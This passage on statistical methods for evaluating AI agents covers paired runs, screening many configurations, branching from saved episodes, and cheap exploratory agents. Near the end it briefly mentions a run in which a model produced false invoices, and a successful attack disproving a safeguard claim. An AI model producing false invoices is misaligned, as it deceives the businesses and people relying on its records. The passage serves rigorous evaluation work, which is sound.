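With σ = 10 and ten runs of each configuration, the standard error of the difference in means is 4.5 points without pairing and 2.0 points if paired runs have a correlation of 0.8. Reaching 2.0 points without pairing would take 50 runs of each configuration.

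The correlation between paired runs can disappear if they stop using the same random numbers for the same events. In a housing model, one extra sale can shift every later draw unless each household has its own random number series. Two language models, or one model with two prompts, soon write different text, and a shared seed then does little to match their choices. Pairing also doesn't measure how widely one configuration's results vary, and the evaluator still needs many pairs, each with a new seed.

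Another way to save money is to run many configurations once and repeat only a few. Four design choices with two options each give 16 configurations. If each configuration is run once, every option appears in eight runs, so the estimated average effect of a choice has a standard error of 5 points when σ is 10. This is as precise as comparing two configurations with eight runs each, and the same 16 runs estimate the effects of all four choices.

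The highest score in such a screen is misleading, though. Even if all 16 configurations were equally good, the highest score would be expected to land almost 18 points above the true average by luck. The evaluator should therefore run the leading candidates again and leave the screening scores out of the final estimate. Screening can also discard a configuration after one unlucky run, or promote one that usually does well but sometimes fails badly.

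Evaluators can also concentrate repeat runs on unstable tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test points. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Further runs of those 16 would be the most informative, but the tasks that look stable still need occasional checks, because a task with a 10% failure rate passes five times in a row 59% of the time.

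Saving an episode partway through and branching from it means the beginning is simulated only once. *Business Arena* can restore the market, the agent's files and the exact text in the model's context. Thirty full runs of its 30-day episode take 900 simulated days, while 30 branches from one run at day 20 take 320. The branches share the first 20 days, so they measure only the variation that arises afterwards. Five branches at day 20 from each of six separate runs take 420 days and capture some of the variation from both before and after that point.

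Branching can also be used to find good results rather than measure typical ones. Pan and colleagues repeatedly branched Qwen 3.8 Max's runs and kept the two best every five days. The final net worth was $108,878, compared with $93,268 for the best of six independent runs on the same budget. Choosing every day instead gave $93,111. They attribute the lower result to decisions that take longer than a day to pay off. They ran each search once, and ordinary runs of this model had a standard deviation of about $51,000, so chance could explain these gaps.

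Researchers can explore a system with cheaper agents before running the expensive ones. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated how AI companies, funders and customers respond to benchmarks, to find out whether keeping test questions private changes the gap between benchmark scores and customer satisfaction. For each condition, they ran 50 seeds in which simple rules made the companies' decisions and ten in which language models did. The gap changed in the same direction in both versions for 12 of the 13 benchmarks.

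This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both versions used the same scoring rules, which produced most of the effect in the rule-based runs. In a smaller comparison, Dave and colleagues found that the two versions disagreed about the direction of an effect on market concentration. Results can also change between a cheaper language model and a more expensive one. When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated their experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit rose from third to first in the ranking of settings by their effect on the score. Researchers can use a cheap model to explore what to test, but the final estimates, including the spread, have to come from the system that people will use.

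### When one run is enough

One run can prove that an event is possible, as Bottleneck Labs' single run did for Qwen 3.8's false invoices. One successful attack would disprove a claim that a safeguard always works. The evaluator should keep the full record so that others can check that the agent, not a fault in the test, caused the event.

Running each of two configurations once can also reveal a large difference between them if the evaluator already knows the spread. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 14, so chance would produce a gap of at least 40 points less than 1% of the time. For a benchmark of 500 independent tasks, the formula in the first section gives an upper limit of 2.2 points for the standard deviation without any repeat runs. Using an estimate from another configuration is riskier because its spread may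 be different, as it was between the Sydney periods.

Secchi and Seri exclude exploratory models from their advice on statistical power, including models used to observe emergent behaviour or describe it in detail. A single run can expose a bug, suggest a mechanism or show readers what an episode looks like. A researcher who uses one run to illustrate an ensemble should choose it by a stated rule, such as taking the run closest to the median.

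A deterministic program gives the same result every time it runs on the same input, so one run per input is enough. The committees that Shimao and colleagues ran on a single GPU were deterministic, but many of their decisions changed when the wording changed. For such a system, the evaluator should use the rest of the budget to test perturbations. A checklist such as TRAILS can help choose them.
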